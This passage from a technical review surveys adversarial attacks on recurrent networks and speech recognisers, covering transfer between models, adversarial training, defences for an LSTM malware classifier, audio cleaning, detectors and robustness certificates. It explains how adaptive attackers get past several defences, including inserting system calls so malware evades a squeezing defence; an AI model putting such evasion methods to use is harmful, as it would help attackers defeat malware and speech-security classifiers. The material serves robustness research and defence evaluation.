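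They trained five copies in the same way and attacked each one, trying to turn every word into every other word. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation. Then they changed one part of the design at a time, retrained the copies, and measured how often the attacker's word transferred:

| Change to the recogniser | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
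| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four words per recording instead of one | 4% |

Removing the recurrent layer more than doubled the transfer rate, so recurrence seems to hinder transfer. Switching to a single label raised the rate even more, though that model kept its recurrent layer. A recurrent network that classifies whole sequences may therefore be about as exposed to transferred attacks as an image classifier. Transfer can also fail without recurrence, since the rate was again 0% for large recognisers with no recurrent layer trained on 1,000 hours of speech.

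Longer sentences transfer less often largely because every word must transfer. If each word has an independent 42% chance of transferring, all four words in a phrase transfer about 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. For a 15-word sentence, the chance is about two in a million. Even at the convolutional version's 88% per word, it would be 15%. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because real recognisers don't treat words independently and DeepSpeech resisted even three-word phrases.

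### Perturbations that fit one model too closely

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dispute the idea that speech recognition is inherently resistant. In their survey, *SoK*, they argue that the earlier perturbations were overfitted, meaning that they relied on peculiarities of the one model used to compute them. They ran the same gradient attack on an early version of DeepSpeech, but added a noise model to make the perturbations sturdier and confined them to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 hertz.

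Researchers tried to hide ten phrases in two-second clips of songs, and five of the phrases transferred to at least one other system. For "where is my car", 140 of 141 saved versions worked on the next release of DeepSpeech and 120 worked on Microsoft's commercial speech service. For "turn off the light", none of the 92 versions worked on the next release of DeepSpeech, but 87 worked on Microsoft's service. The versions of each phrase are successive stages of one attack, so five phrases out of ten is a better measure of success than these counts.

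The perturbations were also loud, so the experiment shows that gradient attacks on speech can transfer, but not that quiet ones do. Chen and colleagues report signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 4 to 12 decibels, which means the perturbations had 25% to 64% of the music's amplitude. At 20 decibels the figure would be 10%, and at 30 decibels about 3%. They counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or Microsoft's five. They also got better results when the timing of the hidden words was close to that of normal speech, so the perturbations may have worked partly by resembling the spoken command.

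Another remedy for overfitting is to attack an ensemble of many variants of a model together. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, created variants of a single model with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step of the attack. They hid the phrase "turn off the light" in 20 recordings and tried them on three commercial speech services. With dropout, 11 to 13 of the 20 recordings worked on each service, compared with one or two without dropout or added noise.

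Adding random noise during the attack had erratic effects. A moderate level raised the number of successes to between 8 and 10, a stronger level reduced it to zero, and a still stronger one raised it to 11 or 12 but completely covered the original recording. Guo and colleagues also queried the services repeatedly while they built each perturbation, which gave them feedback that a pure transfer attack lacks, and they counted a success if any attempt worked. Their source model combined a neural network with older statistical methods, and the designs of the commercial services are secret, so the results can't show how much recurrence matters.

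### Untargeted attacks and pretrained models

An attacker who only wants to ruin a transcription has an easier task than one who wants to force a particular transcription. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared both aims on LSTMs, Transformers and Wav2Vec 2.0. Wav2Vec 2.0 is also a Transformer, but it has self-supervised pretraining, in which it learns from unlabelled recordings before it is trained on transcripts.

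The table shows some of their results. The untargeted attack, PGD at 25 decibels, succeeds when the word error rate is high. The last column compares the output with the attacker's chosen sentence, so a low error rate there means success.

| Source → target | Normal error | Error after untargeted attack | Error relative to the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM → LSTM with the same encoder | 5.0% | 121% | 85.8% |
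| Transformer → LSTM | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| LSTM → Transformer | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 → copy with less transcript training | 6.3% | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Large Wav2Vec 2.0 → smaller one | 3.5% | 37.5% | 62.7% |

The two LSTMs share an encoder, the part that turns sound into internal features, so they are more like two versions of one model than independent models. The untargeted attack transferred almost perfectly between them, but the targeted attack failed to transfer. Between LSTMs and Transformers, the untargeted attack roughly tripled the error rate in one direction and multiplied it by about eight in the other. Olivier and Raj did not test random noise at the same loudness, so some of the smaller increase may come from ordinary sensitivity to noise.

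Even with full access to the models, targeted attacks succeeded on only 66% and 91% of recordings for the two LSTMs, compared with 100% for every other model, and the perturbations for the LSTMs were louder. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) also found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a Transformer.

Olivier and Raj followed up the partial success between Wav2Vec 2.0 models with a larger test, joined by Hadi Abdullah, the first author of both studies that reported failures. In *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), the three attacked Wav2Vec 2.0 and a similar model, HuBERT, together and kept dropout on. The perturbations averaged 30 decibels, much quieter than those of Chen and colleagues. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj then played the same 85 recordings to 12 other recognisers.

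Six models with similar pretraining data reproduced the attacker's sentence with 50% to 81% word accuracy. Two models pretrained on different data reached about 20%. Four models without self-supervised pretraining reached only 6% to 8%, but they still mistranscribed the real speech, with word error rates of 63% to 91%.

One of those four, CRDNN, contains recurrent layers. Its accuracy for the attacker's sentence was 5.9% and its error rate on the real speech was 86%, compared with 6.5% and 91% for a Transformer that also had no pretraining. Pretraining had a large effect on the results in this comparison, while recurrence had little visible effect.

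Olivier and colleagues tested whether pretraining matters by training Wav2Vec 2.0 models without it. When targeted attacks made for one of these models were tried on another, 19% to 22% of the characters matched the target sentence, little more than the 15% to 20% that two unrelated sentences share. Removing recurrence is therefore not enough to make targeted attacks transfer. The researchers suggest that pretraining leads separate models to learn overlapping features, which one perturbation can exploit in all of them.

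### From a convolutional substitute to an LSTM

Gong and Poellabauer provide the clearest case of gradient-sign perturbations crossing from a convolutional network to a recurrent one. Having found gradients close to zero for most of their LSTM's input, they computed the attack on a substitute that replaced the LSTM with convolutional layers. The two networks performed similarly before the attack. These are the error rates before and after two gradient-sign steps on the substitute:

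| Task | ε | Convolutional substitute | LSTM target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% |
| Angry or sad speech | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% |
| Speaker, out of four | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% |

On the emotion task, the LSTM's error rate ended up at almost 50%, the rate for random guessing. In each of these tasks, the network predicts a single label. Abdullah and colleagues later found 99% transfer in that setting with a recurrent layer in place. Both networks also begin with convolutional layers of the same design, which process each frame before the architectures diverge. Gong and Poellabauer think that these layers learned similar features in both networks, which would help the perturbation transfer.

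Oddly, the attack did more damage to the LSTM than to the substitute network whose gradients produced it. The LSTM's error hardly changed at small values of ε and then rose abruptly, while the substitute's error rose steadily. The LSTM may have been more sensitive to any noise above a certain level. Gong and Poellabauer do not report testing the networks with random noise of equal strength, so it is unknown how much of the damage came from the gradient's signs.

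In Wang and colleagues' tests on time series, a transfer attack on LSTMs had an average success rate of 19.54%, compared with about 72% for FGSM with full access to the model.

### Current speech recognisers

Widely used speech recognisers have largely moved away from recurrence. Xie and colleagues trace the change from DeepSpeech 2, which had recurrent layers, to Wav2Vec 2.0 and then OpenAI's Whisper, both built on Transformers. Whisper produces text one token at a time, but it does not compress the past into a hidden state as an LSTM does.

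Many organisations fine-tune a public model of this kind, which means training it further on their own recordings. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested whether keeping the fine-tuned weights secret protects the model. They computed untargeted perturbations on four public models, at a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 decibels, and applied them to 12 copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker never queried the copies. The copies' average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and even the most resistant copy reached 68.4%. Copies fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of data were still vulnerable.

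The 2020 DeepSpeech study had anticipated this exception, suggesting that perturbations might transfer between a model and its fine-tuned copy because fine-tuning changes the decision boundaries little. Such transfer is a serious weakness in practice, but a fine-tuned copy starts from the public model's weights, so the result doesn't show how well perturbations transfer between models trained separately.

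Recent findings on transfer between separate models are mixed. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) still describes poor transfer as the normal result for attacks computed on a single model. When Xie and colleagues tried attacks developed for Wav2Vec 2.0 on a small version of Whisper, its word error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of normal. By contrast, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports transfer from Whisper to both Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Its attack alters learned features of the speech and rebuilds the sound from them, instead of adding a small change to each sample of the waveform. All these recent tests used Transformer-based targets, so it remains an open question how well perturbations transfer between current recurrent designs, such as state-space models.

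## Which defences have worked in experiments?

Researchers have tried to protect recurrent networks by training them on attacked inputs (adversarial training), by cleaning inputs before the network processes them, and by detecting attacked inputs so that the system can reject them. Most of these defences work well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Few studies have tested them against an attacker who does, and in those tests the defences usually lost much of their effect. Adversarial training has the best general record, but most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

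An attacker who knows about a defence can build it into the attack, which is then called an adaptive attack. If a system smooths its input, for example, the attacker computes the gradient through the smoothing step and finds a perturbation that survives it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though their inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that nobody can automate such tests. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes adversarial training as one of the few defences that have kept any advantage under adaptive attacks. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the attacker knew about the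 defence.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of J(x + η, y; θ) ]

Nobody can solve the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with an attack such as FGSM or PGD. The program attacks a batch of examples, then works on the defender's problem, the outer minimum, by updating the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. It then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

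For the linear recurrent network from an earlier section, h_t = w h_{t−1} + x_t, the worst perturbation can be calculated exactly. If the score is the final state, the worst perturbation within a per-step budget moves it towards the wrong answer by the shift calculated in that section, which grows with the size of w. Adversarial training is then the same as ordinary training with this amount subtracted from the score of every positive example and added to the score of every negative one. It therefore favours a smaller recurrent weight and a shorter memory, which conflicts with accuracy if the task depends on early inputs. Gates and tanh make the calculation harder, but the same effect probably occurs in an LSTM.

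The extra computation for adversarial training depends on the number of attack steps. FGSM adds one forward and one backward pass per batch, which roughly doubles the work. Ten-step PGD adds ten of each. For sequences of 1,000 time steps, a batch then takes 22,000 sequential steps, compared with 2,000 in ordinary training.

The result also depends on how well the training attack finds the worst perturbations. If it misses them, the network can learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to others. This seems to have happened to the S4 state-space model that Qi and colleagues trained, which withstood PGD but not AutoAttack.

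### Perturbing word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, were, as far as they knew, the first to improve a recurrent network with adversarial training. They used an LSTM with 1,024 hidden units, pretrained as a language model, and perturbed the embeddings of all the words in a text at once during training. They used the L2 form of the gradient step, so a single perturbation budget, ε, covered the whole sequence. They also had to rescale the embeddings to a fixed variance, because otherwise the network could have made them so large that a perturbation of size ε no longer mattered.

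A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that changes the network's predicted probabilities most and penalises that change, so the network can also learn from unlabelled text. The table shows error rates on ordinary, unattacked test texts:

| Dataset | Without adversarial training | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
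| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short review snippets) | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% |

Random perturbations helped much less than adversarial ones, reducing the IMDB error only to 7.20% when Miyato and colleagues used the same labelled examples. Adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary reviews, whereas hardened image classifiers usually lose accuracy on ordinary images. The small perturbation budget may explain part of this difference. An ε of 5 worked well on IMDB. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, it moves each embedding by about 0.3, while a typical embedding has a length of about 16. Perturbations this small mainly reduce overfitting.

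Miyato and colleagues state that they do not intend their adversarial training as a defence, because an attacker can submit only real words and probably has no access to the embedding layer. The training did move some words with opposite meanings apart. "Bad" was the third-closest word to "good" without adversarial training and the nineteenth-closest with it. This might make a swap between them easier for the network to detect, but they did not test any word-replacement attacks.

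To reduce computation on long texts, training limited backpropagation and the perturbations to at most the first and last 400 words of each review. The longest IMDB review has 2,506 words, so at least 1,706 of its words were left unperturbed. Few reviews are that long, but an attacker would not be limited to perturbing words near the ends.

### Training against one kind of attacker

Training against one attacker can leave a model exposed to another. Xu and colleagues, whose limit on jumps between neighbouring steps is described in the section on budgets, tested this on agents that control a simulated ball or car. The agents earn rewards for circling or moving quickly, and receive a safety penalty when they enter a dangerous area or break a speed limit. The agents' networks are feed-forward, so the results cover attacks linked across time but not the protection of a recurrent memory.

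One attacker perturbs each observation independently to raise the expected safety cost. The other obeys the limit on jumps and tries to raise the cost and lower the reward together. Xu and colleagues compared an undefended agent, an agent trained against the independent attacker, and one trained with their own method, TCRL. These are the average safety costs, where lower is better:

| Task | Attacker | No defence | Trained against independent attacker | TCRL |
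|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | Independent | 76.36 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| Ball, circling | Linked | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 |
| Ball, running | Independent | 10.59 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| Ball, running | Linked | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 |
| Car, circling | Independent | 25.58 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| Car, circling | Linked | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Car, running | Independent | 282 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Car, running | Linked | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

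In all four tasks, each method did better against the kind of attacker it was designed for. The largest difference was in the ball-running task, where training against the independent attacker resulted in a cost of 29.32 under the linked attack.

TCRL calculates bounds on the actions that allowed perturbations could cause, and trains a second network to estimate the highest safety cost that could follow, rather than training against a particular attacker. It also penalises rewards that follow a predictable pattern over time, to make it harder for an attacker to learn from past rewards. Removing the cost estimate raised the ball-running cost under the linked attack from 1.56 to 27.60.

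Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces the safety cost by a factor of up to 190.77. That figure compares TCRL with an agent trained on random noise, whose cost in the car-running task was 34.52. TCRL's cost was 0.18, half that of the agent trained against the independent attacker (0.36).

The linked attacker had some knowledge of the defended agent, because it used estimates of how each action would affect that agent's future rewards and costs. Yet the TCRL agents earned more reward under this attack than with no attack. In the car-running task, the reward rose from 760 to 900. Xu and colleagues explain that TCRL gives up some reward for safety in normal conditions, and that this caution helps under attack. That may explain the low costs, but not why an attack meant to lower the reward raised it. The attacker evidently did not find the most damaging perturbation, so the true worst case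 is probably worse than the results in the table.

### Forecasters tested with old perturbations

Galib and Bashyal retrained their seven types of network on a mixture of original and attacked series, with a separate model for each attack. The table shows some of the results. The eye-state figures are accuracies, and the power figures are forecast errors (RMSE):

| Task | Network | No attack | FGSM, before → after training | PGD, before → after training |
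|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye state | LSTM | 82% | 59% → 81% | 62% → 65% |
| Eye state | GRU | 81% | 59% → 81% | 61% → 65% |
| Eye state | Plain recurrent | 75% | 65% → 71% | 66% → 63% |
| Eye state | Convolutional | 77% | 66% → 78% | 65% → 67% |
| Power use | LSTM | 0.03 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| Power use | GRU | 0.02 | 0.28 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Power use | Plain recurrent | 0.02 | 0.27 → 0.07 | 0.22 → 0.08 |
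| Power use | Convolutional | 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.07 |

Adversarial training removed most of the damage from FGSM, although the LSTM's error on hurricane intensity fell only from 0.30 to 0.29. On the eye-state task, training did little against PGD, and the plain recurrent network got worse. Galib and Bashyal conclude that the LSTM and GRU recover slightly better than the other networks, but on the power data the convolutional network recovered better than both.

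The test itself is a bigger problem, because Galib and Bashyal evaluated the retrained models on "the original perturbed testing data". This suggests that they reused perturbations computed for the models before retraining. If so, the table measures how well old perturbations transfer to the retrained models. A real attacker would compute new gradients from the retrained model, so the "after" figures would probably be worse. Galib and Bashyal's budgets are uncertain here too, and they do not report the retrained models' accuracy on clean data.

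The same doubt affects Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, who report larger improvements. They trained an LSTM to forecast a household's daily electricity use, with all values scaled to between 0 and 1, and an LSTM encoder-decoder to predict how many days a hard disk has left before it fails. The hard-disk readings run from 0 to 255. The table shows the forecast errors (RMSE) before and after training on a mixture of clean and attacked data:

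| Forecast | Attack | Range of ε | No attack, before training | Under attack, before training | Under attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | FGSM | 0.05–0.25 | 0.076 | 0.117–0.375 | 0.078–0.093 |
| Electricity | Iterated | 0.05–0.25 | 0.076 | 0.129–0.458 | 0.086–0.107 |
| Hard disks | FGSM | 3–11 | 0.072 | 0.124–0.298 | 0.022–0.048 |
| Hard disks | Iterated | 3–11 | 0.072 | 0.134–0.361 | 0.013 |

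On the electricity data, training on iterated attacks raised the model's error on clean data only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.080. Krishan and colleagues also tried perturbing the gradients inside each layer during training, which was usually less effective.

The main claim is that training reduced the error by up to 72.41% for electricity and 94.81% for hard disks. Both percentages compare the average error on attacked data before training with the error on clean data afterwards. When both errors are measured on attacked data, the reduction falls to about 67% for electricity and hardly changes for hard disks.

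The hard-disk result is suspiciously good. After training, the model's error under the iterated attack was less than a fifth of the original model's error with no attack, and it stayed at 0.013 whether ε was 3 or 11. The larger training set may have made the model a better forecaster. The constant error also suggests that the perturbations no longer worked against the new model. Krishan and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations after training.

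### Six defences for a malware classifier

In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) defended an LSTM that recognises malware from its system calls. These are the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or send data. The LSTM reads windows of 140 calls, each belonging to one of 314 types, and was 91.81% accurate before they added any defence.

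The attacker uses gradients to choose extra calls that make a malicious program look harmless, and may insert up to 93 per window. The attacker never removes or changes existing calls, because that could stop the malware from working. The inputs are discrete and no ε limits the size of a change, so this is not a norm-bounded gradient-sign attack, and the success rates do not carry over to attacks on sensor readings or sound.

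Rosenberg and colleagues compared six defences:

- **Sequence squeezing** replaces similar calls with a single representative and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes.
- **Generated sequences** come from two networks, one trained on harmless programs and one on malware. The system classifies whichever generated sequence is closest to the input.
- **Nearest neighbour** classifies the training sequence closest to the input instead of the input itself.
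- **An ensemble** averages the outputs of nine LSTMs. In some versions, each LSTM reads a different stretch of the program's calls.
- **Adversarial signatures** are runs of five calls that occur in attacked programs but never in harmless training programs. The system rejects any program that contains one.
- **Adversarial training** replaces 14,000 malicious training examples with attacked versions.

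The table shows the percentage of attacks that each defence stopped. The "unaware" attackers ignored the defence, and the black-box ones worked from a substitute model. The "aware" attacker knew the weights and the defence. For ensembles, the table shows the version that did best against the aware attacker.

| Defence | Unaware, white-box | Unaware, black-box | Aware | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
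| Sequence squeezing | 86.96% | 48.57% | 38.76% | 90.81% |
| Generated sequences | 50.49% | 57.38% | 13.18% | 64.55% |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.78% | 56.12% | 11.68% | 87.85% |
| Ensemble | 86.27% | 56.79% | 27.19% | 92.21% |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.36% | 75.38% | 11.65% | 91.81% |
| Adversarial training | 48.32% | 12.39% | 11.16% | 91.81% |

Rosenberg and colleagues report that their methods cut the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%, but this holds only for white-box attackers who were unaware of the defence. Against an aware attacker, even sequence squeezing, the best of the six defences, let through about 61% of attacks, and the others let through 73% to 89%.

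In the adversarial training row, the aware attacker simply computed the attack on the retrained classifier, while the unaware white-box attacker apparently used the original one. Retraining stopped 48% of the unaware attacker's attacks but only 11% of the aware attacker's. If the forecasting studies reused perturbations computed before retraining, their defences could look much stronger than they are.

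Sequence squeezing works in four stages:

1. Learn an embedding for each type of call, so that calls used in similar contexts get similar embeddings.
2. Merge the two closest embeddings, and repeat until only half of the groups remain, 157 instead of 314.
3. Replace each call in the program with its group's representative.
4. Run the classifier on both the original and the squeezed sequence, and reject the program if the two confidence scores differ by more than 0.18. This was the largest difference in the training data.

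For example, the calls HttpSendRequestA and HttpSendRequestW both send a web request, but malware uses the first more often. An attacker might use the second because it looks less suspicious. Squeezing turns it back into the first, so the substitution doesn't affect the classifier. The method reduces accuracy by one percentage point and requires running the classifier twice. Squeezing further, to a third of the original vocabulary, merged unrelated calls and reduced accuracy by 7%.

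To get past squeezing, the aware attacker inserts only calls that squeezing leaves unchanged. It attacks the original and squeezed sequences together until both look harmless and their scores are close enough. Rosenberg and colleagues stopped this attack after ten rounds and counted it as a failure if it had not yet succeeded. An attacker who ran more rounds might do better, so 38.76% is an optimistic estimate of the protection.

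They also report that all the defences worked adequately against randomly inserted calls, but their figures contradict this for the nearest-neighbour defence. Random insertions succeeded 22.97% of the time against the undefended classifier and 59.44% of the time with the nearest-neighbour defence, so the defence made the classifier more vulnerable to this simple attack.

Rosenberg and colleagues argue that an imperfect defence is still useful because it stops simple attacks and makes the others harder to carry out. An attacker who needs one particular program to get through may have to rebuild it if the defence catches it. The odds are better for an attacker with several programs, a case Rosenberg and colleagues consider less realistic. If each program has an independent 61% chance of getting past sequence squeezing, at least one of two will get through about 85% of the time.

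### Cleaning sound before recognition

Cleaning methods are meant to remove the perturbation from an input and leave the signal intact. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), Yang, Li and colleagues tested several of these methods on the recurrent speech recogniser DeepSpeech, using Carlini and Wagner's attack to make it output a chosen phrase. They then redesigned the attack to survive each method.

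The table shows results for 50 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The second and third columns give the word error rate with cleaning as a multiple of the rate without it. The last column compares the loudest point of the adaptive perturbation with the loudest point of the speech.

| Cleaning method | Error on attacked speech | Error on clean speech | Success of adaptive attack | Size of adaptive perturbation |
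|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the sampling rate | 0.40 | 3.87 | 92% | 8.5% |
| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 0.28 | 1.13 | 98% | 28% |
| Median of neighbouring samples | 0.34 | 1.18 | 98% | 6.6% |

Each method removed more than half of the error when the attacker ignored it, but adaptive attacks, which required only simple changes, succeeded at least 92% of the time. Against rounding, the attacker changes samples only by multiples of 256, which rounding preserves. Against a lower sampling rate, the attacker perturbs only the samples that the system keeps. Against the median, the attacker passes the gradient to whichever sample is the median.

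Rounding forced the attacker to make more noise, raising the perturbation's peak from 1.6% of the speech's peak to 28%. Yang and colleagues write that listeners can ignore this increase, but 28% is outside the range they describe as tolerable. Rounding therefore gave some protection against quiet attacks, though not against attacks in general.

Rounding appeared even more effective in an easier test, in which Yang and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that recognises single spoken commands, changing each sample by at most 5. Rounding to multiples of 256 reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 2.1%, while accuracy on clean recordings fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%. But this rounding erases most changes of 5 or less, so the result is little evidence of how well it works against larger or better-designed perturbations.

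Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, tried another kind of cleaning. They observed that perturbations often contain high frequencies, so they tried to remove the parts of the sound that change fastest. One method is a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above about 7,000 hertz. The other, slow feature analysis, takes each pair of neighbouring samples, a and b, and forms the five quantities a, b, a², ab and b². It rescales these to have equal variance and no correlation, then finds the combination that changes least over time. The recogniser receives that combination instead of the original sound.

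They tested both methods on a small recogniser for spoken digits. It combines a feed-forward network with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method for handling sequences, so it has no recurrent layers. They used PGD with ε = 0.5 to make the recogniser output chosen digits. In the third column, a low error rate means that the output matches the attacker's digits and the attack has worked:

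| Cleaning method | Error on clean speech | Error relative to the attacker's digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.46% |
| Low-pass filter | 0.80% | 44.32% |
| Slow features | 2.28% | 43.50% |
| Both | 2.21% | 94.14% |

With both cleaning methods, the attacker almost never got the chosen digits, but errors on clean speech nearly tripled. The transcription could still be wrong when the attack failed. In one example, the speaker said "five seven" and the attack changed the output to "eight six five". After either kind of cleaning, the output was "five five", which got only the first digit right.

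Pizarro and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, and both methods look vulnerable to them. An attacker can compute gradients through both the filter and slow feature analysis, which uses only multiplication and addition once its weights are set. The attacker could put the perturbation in the frequencies that remain. The song perturbations by Chen and colleagues, described in the previous section, lay between 200 and 4,000 hertz, so a 7,000-hertz filter would barely affect them.

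### Checking a recording against its own beginning

Yang and colleagues also proposed a detector that uses the order of sounds in a recording. The system transcribes the first half of the recording separately and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript. For normal speech, the two should nearly match. For a normal recording of "then good bye said the rats and they went home", the first half alone produced "then good bye said the raps". For an attacked recording whose full transcript was "this is an adversarial example", the first half alone produced "thes on adequate".

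The version of DeepSpeech in these experiments reads each recording in both directions, which probably helps the check detect attacks. Its outputs for the first half depend partly on hidden states computed from the second half. The attacker designs the perturbation for the complete recording, so cutting off the end changes the hidden states that the perturbation relies on. In a network that reads only forwards, later sound cannot affect earlier outputs, so the check would have much less to detect.

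Yang and colleagues measure the detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording looks less consistent than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Against non-adaptive attacks, the detector's AUC was 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Mozilla's Common Voice recordings. An LSTM they trained to recognise attacked recordings scored only 0.645 and 0.712.

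They then tried three adaptive attacks. Perturbing only the first half of the recording succeeded 2% of the time. Attacking the two halves separately and joining them failed, because the joined recording no longer produced the attacker's phrase. The third attack was much more effective. It looked for one perturbation that gives the attacker's phrase for the whole recording and the beginning of that phrase for the first part. These are the AUCs for this attack:

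| Part that the attacker prepared for | Part that the defender checked | AUC, comparing words | AUC, comparing characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | First half | 0.607 | 0.518 |
| First half | First two-thirds | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| First half | Random, from 20% to 80% | 0.889 | 0.882 |
| First half, two-thirds and three-quarters | Random, from 20% to 80% | 0.785 | 0.832 |

If the attacker knows which part of the input the defender will check, the detector is barely better than guessing. Choosing the part at random restores much of the protection, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the randomised check is robust. However, when the detector compared words, an attacker who prepared for three possible lengths of that part instead of one reduced the AUC from 0.889 to 0.785. When both sides chose lengths at random, it was about 0.87. An attacker could prepare for many more lengths, or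 draw a new random length at every optimisation step. Tramèr and colleagues found that typical adaptive evaluations are incomplete, and these few attacks do not rule out a better one.

### Looking for jagged perturbations

Another kind of detector looks for traces of the perturbation in the signal itself. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* turns each time series into a recurrence plot, a square image whose brightness at row t and column u is the difference between the values at times t and u. (The name refers to values that recur over time, not to recurrent networks.) A sign perturbation's jumps between +ε and −ε appear in the plot as small specks.

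The detector then applies two standard image operations, one that removes small specks and one that strengthens them. These should hardly change the picture of a clean series, but they do change the picture of an attacked one. The detector computes two summary statistics for each of the three pictures, which gives six numbers per series. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar train an outlier detector on these numbers using only clean series, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

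One detector, which converts each time series into a picture, was tested on 85 datasets from the UCR archive using FGSM and three iterated attacks with ε = 0.1. It ranked above an earlier detector, which failed to produce usable features on 13 of the datasets, and was 3.65 times as fast on average. It loses this speed advantage on long series because the picture grows with the square of the length, and it was slower than the earlier detector on series of 2,709 steps.

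They report how the detectors rank but not what share of attacks each one catches. They also set the outlier detector to flag about a tenth of the clean training series. If it also flags a tenth of new clean series, and one series in 1,000 is under attack, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

The attacked classifier was a ResNet, a convolutional network, but the detector uses only the input, so it could also protect a recurrent network. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector, and left adaptive attacks and Carlini and Wagner's attack to future work. Omitting Carlini and Wagner's attack matters because the other anomaly detectors that Wang and colleagues tested on LSTMs caught it much less often than PGD. An attacker who knows about the recurrence plot could add a penalty for jumps between neighbouring steps, which would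 remove many of the specks that the detector relies on.

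## Can robustness to every allowed perturbation be proved?

Robustness can be proved, but so far mostly for small networks, short sequences or very small perturbation budgets. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, as the adaptive attacks in the previous section showed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer on a given input, so no attack within that budget can succeed on that input.

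An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer for a given input, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.25 and a certificate covers every perturbation up to 0.02, the smallest one that changes the answer lies between 0.02 and 0.25. Failing to certify an input does not prove that it is vulnerable, because most certification methods analyze a simplified network that allows outputs the real one cannot produce.

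### How POPQORN computes a certificate

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, presented what they believed was the first method to give such guarantees for plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The attacker may move the input at every step anywhere within a ball of radius ε around its original value. For a plain tanh network, the method works as follows:

1. Pick a value of ε and calculate the range of the number that enters each tanh.
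2. Enclose each tanh, over its range, between two straight lines.
3. Start from an output score and replace each tanh with one of its lines, working back to the first input. For an upper bound, use the upper line where the state's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. A lower bound reverses the choice.
4. Calculate the extreme values of the resulting linear functions. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size ε at one step changes a linear function by at most ε‖c‖_q, where c holds that step's coefficients and 1/p + 1/q = 1 for a budget in the Lp norm. Under an L-infinity budget, ‖c‖_q is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.
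5. Check whether the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for all the others. If it is, try a larger ε, and otherwise a smaller one. This binary search ends at the largest ε that the method can certify.

The search is necessary because the lines depend on ε. A larger ε widens the ranges, and a line fits a curve less closely over a wider range.

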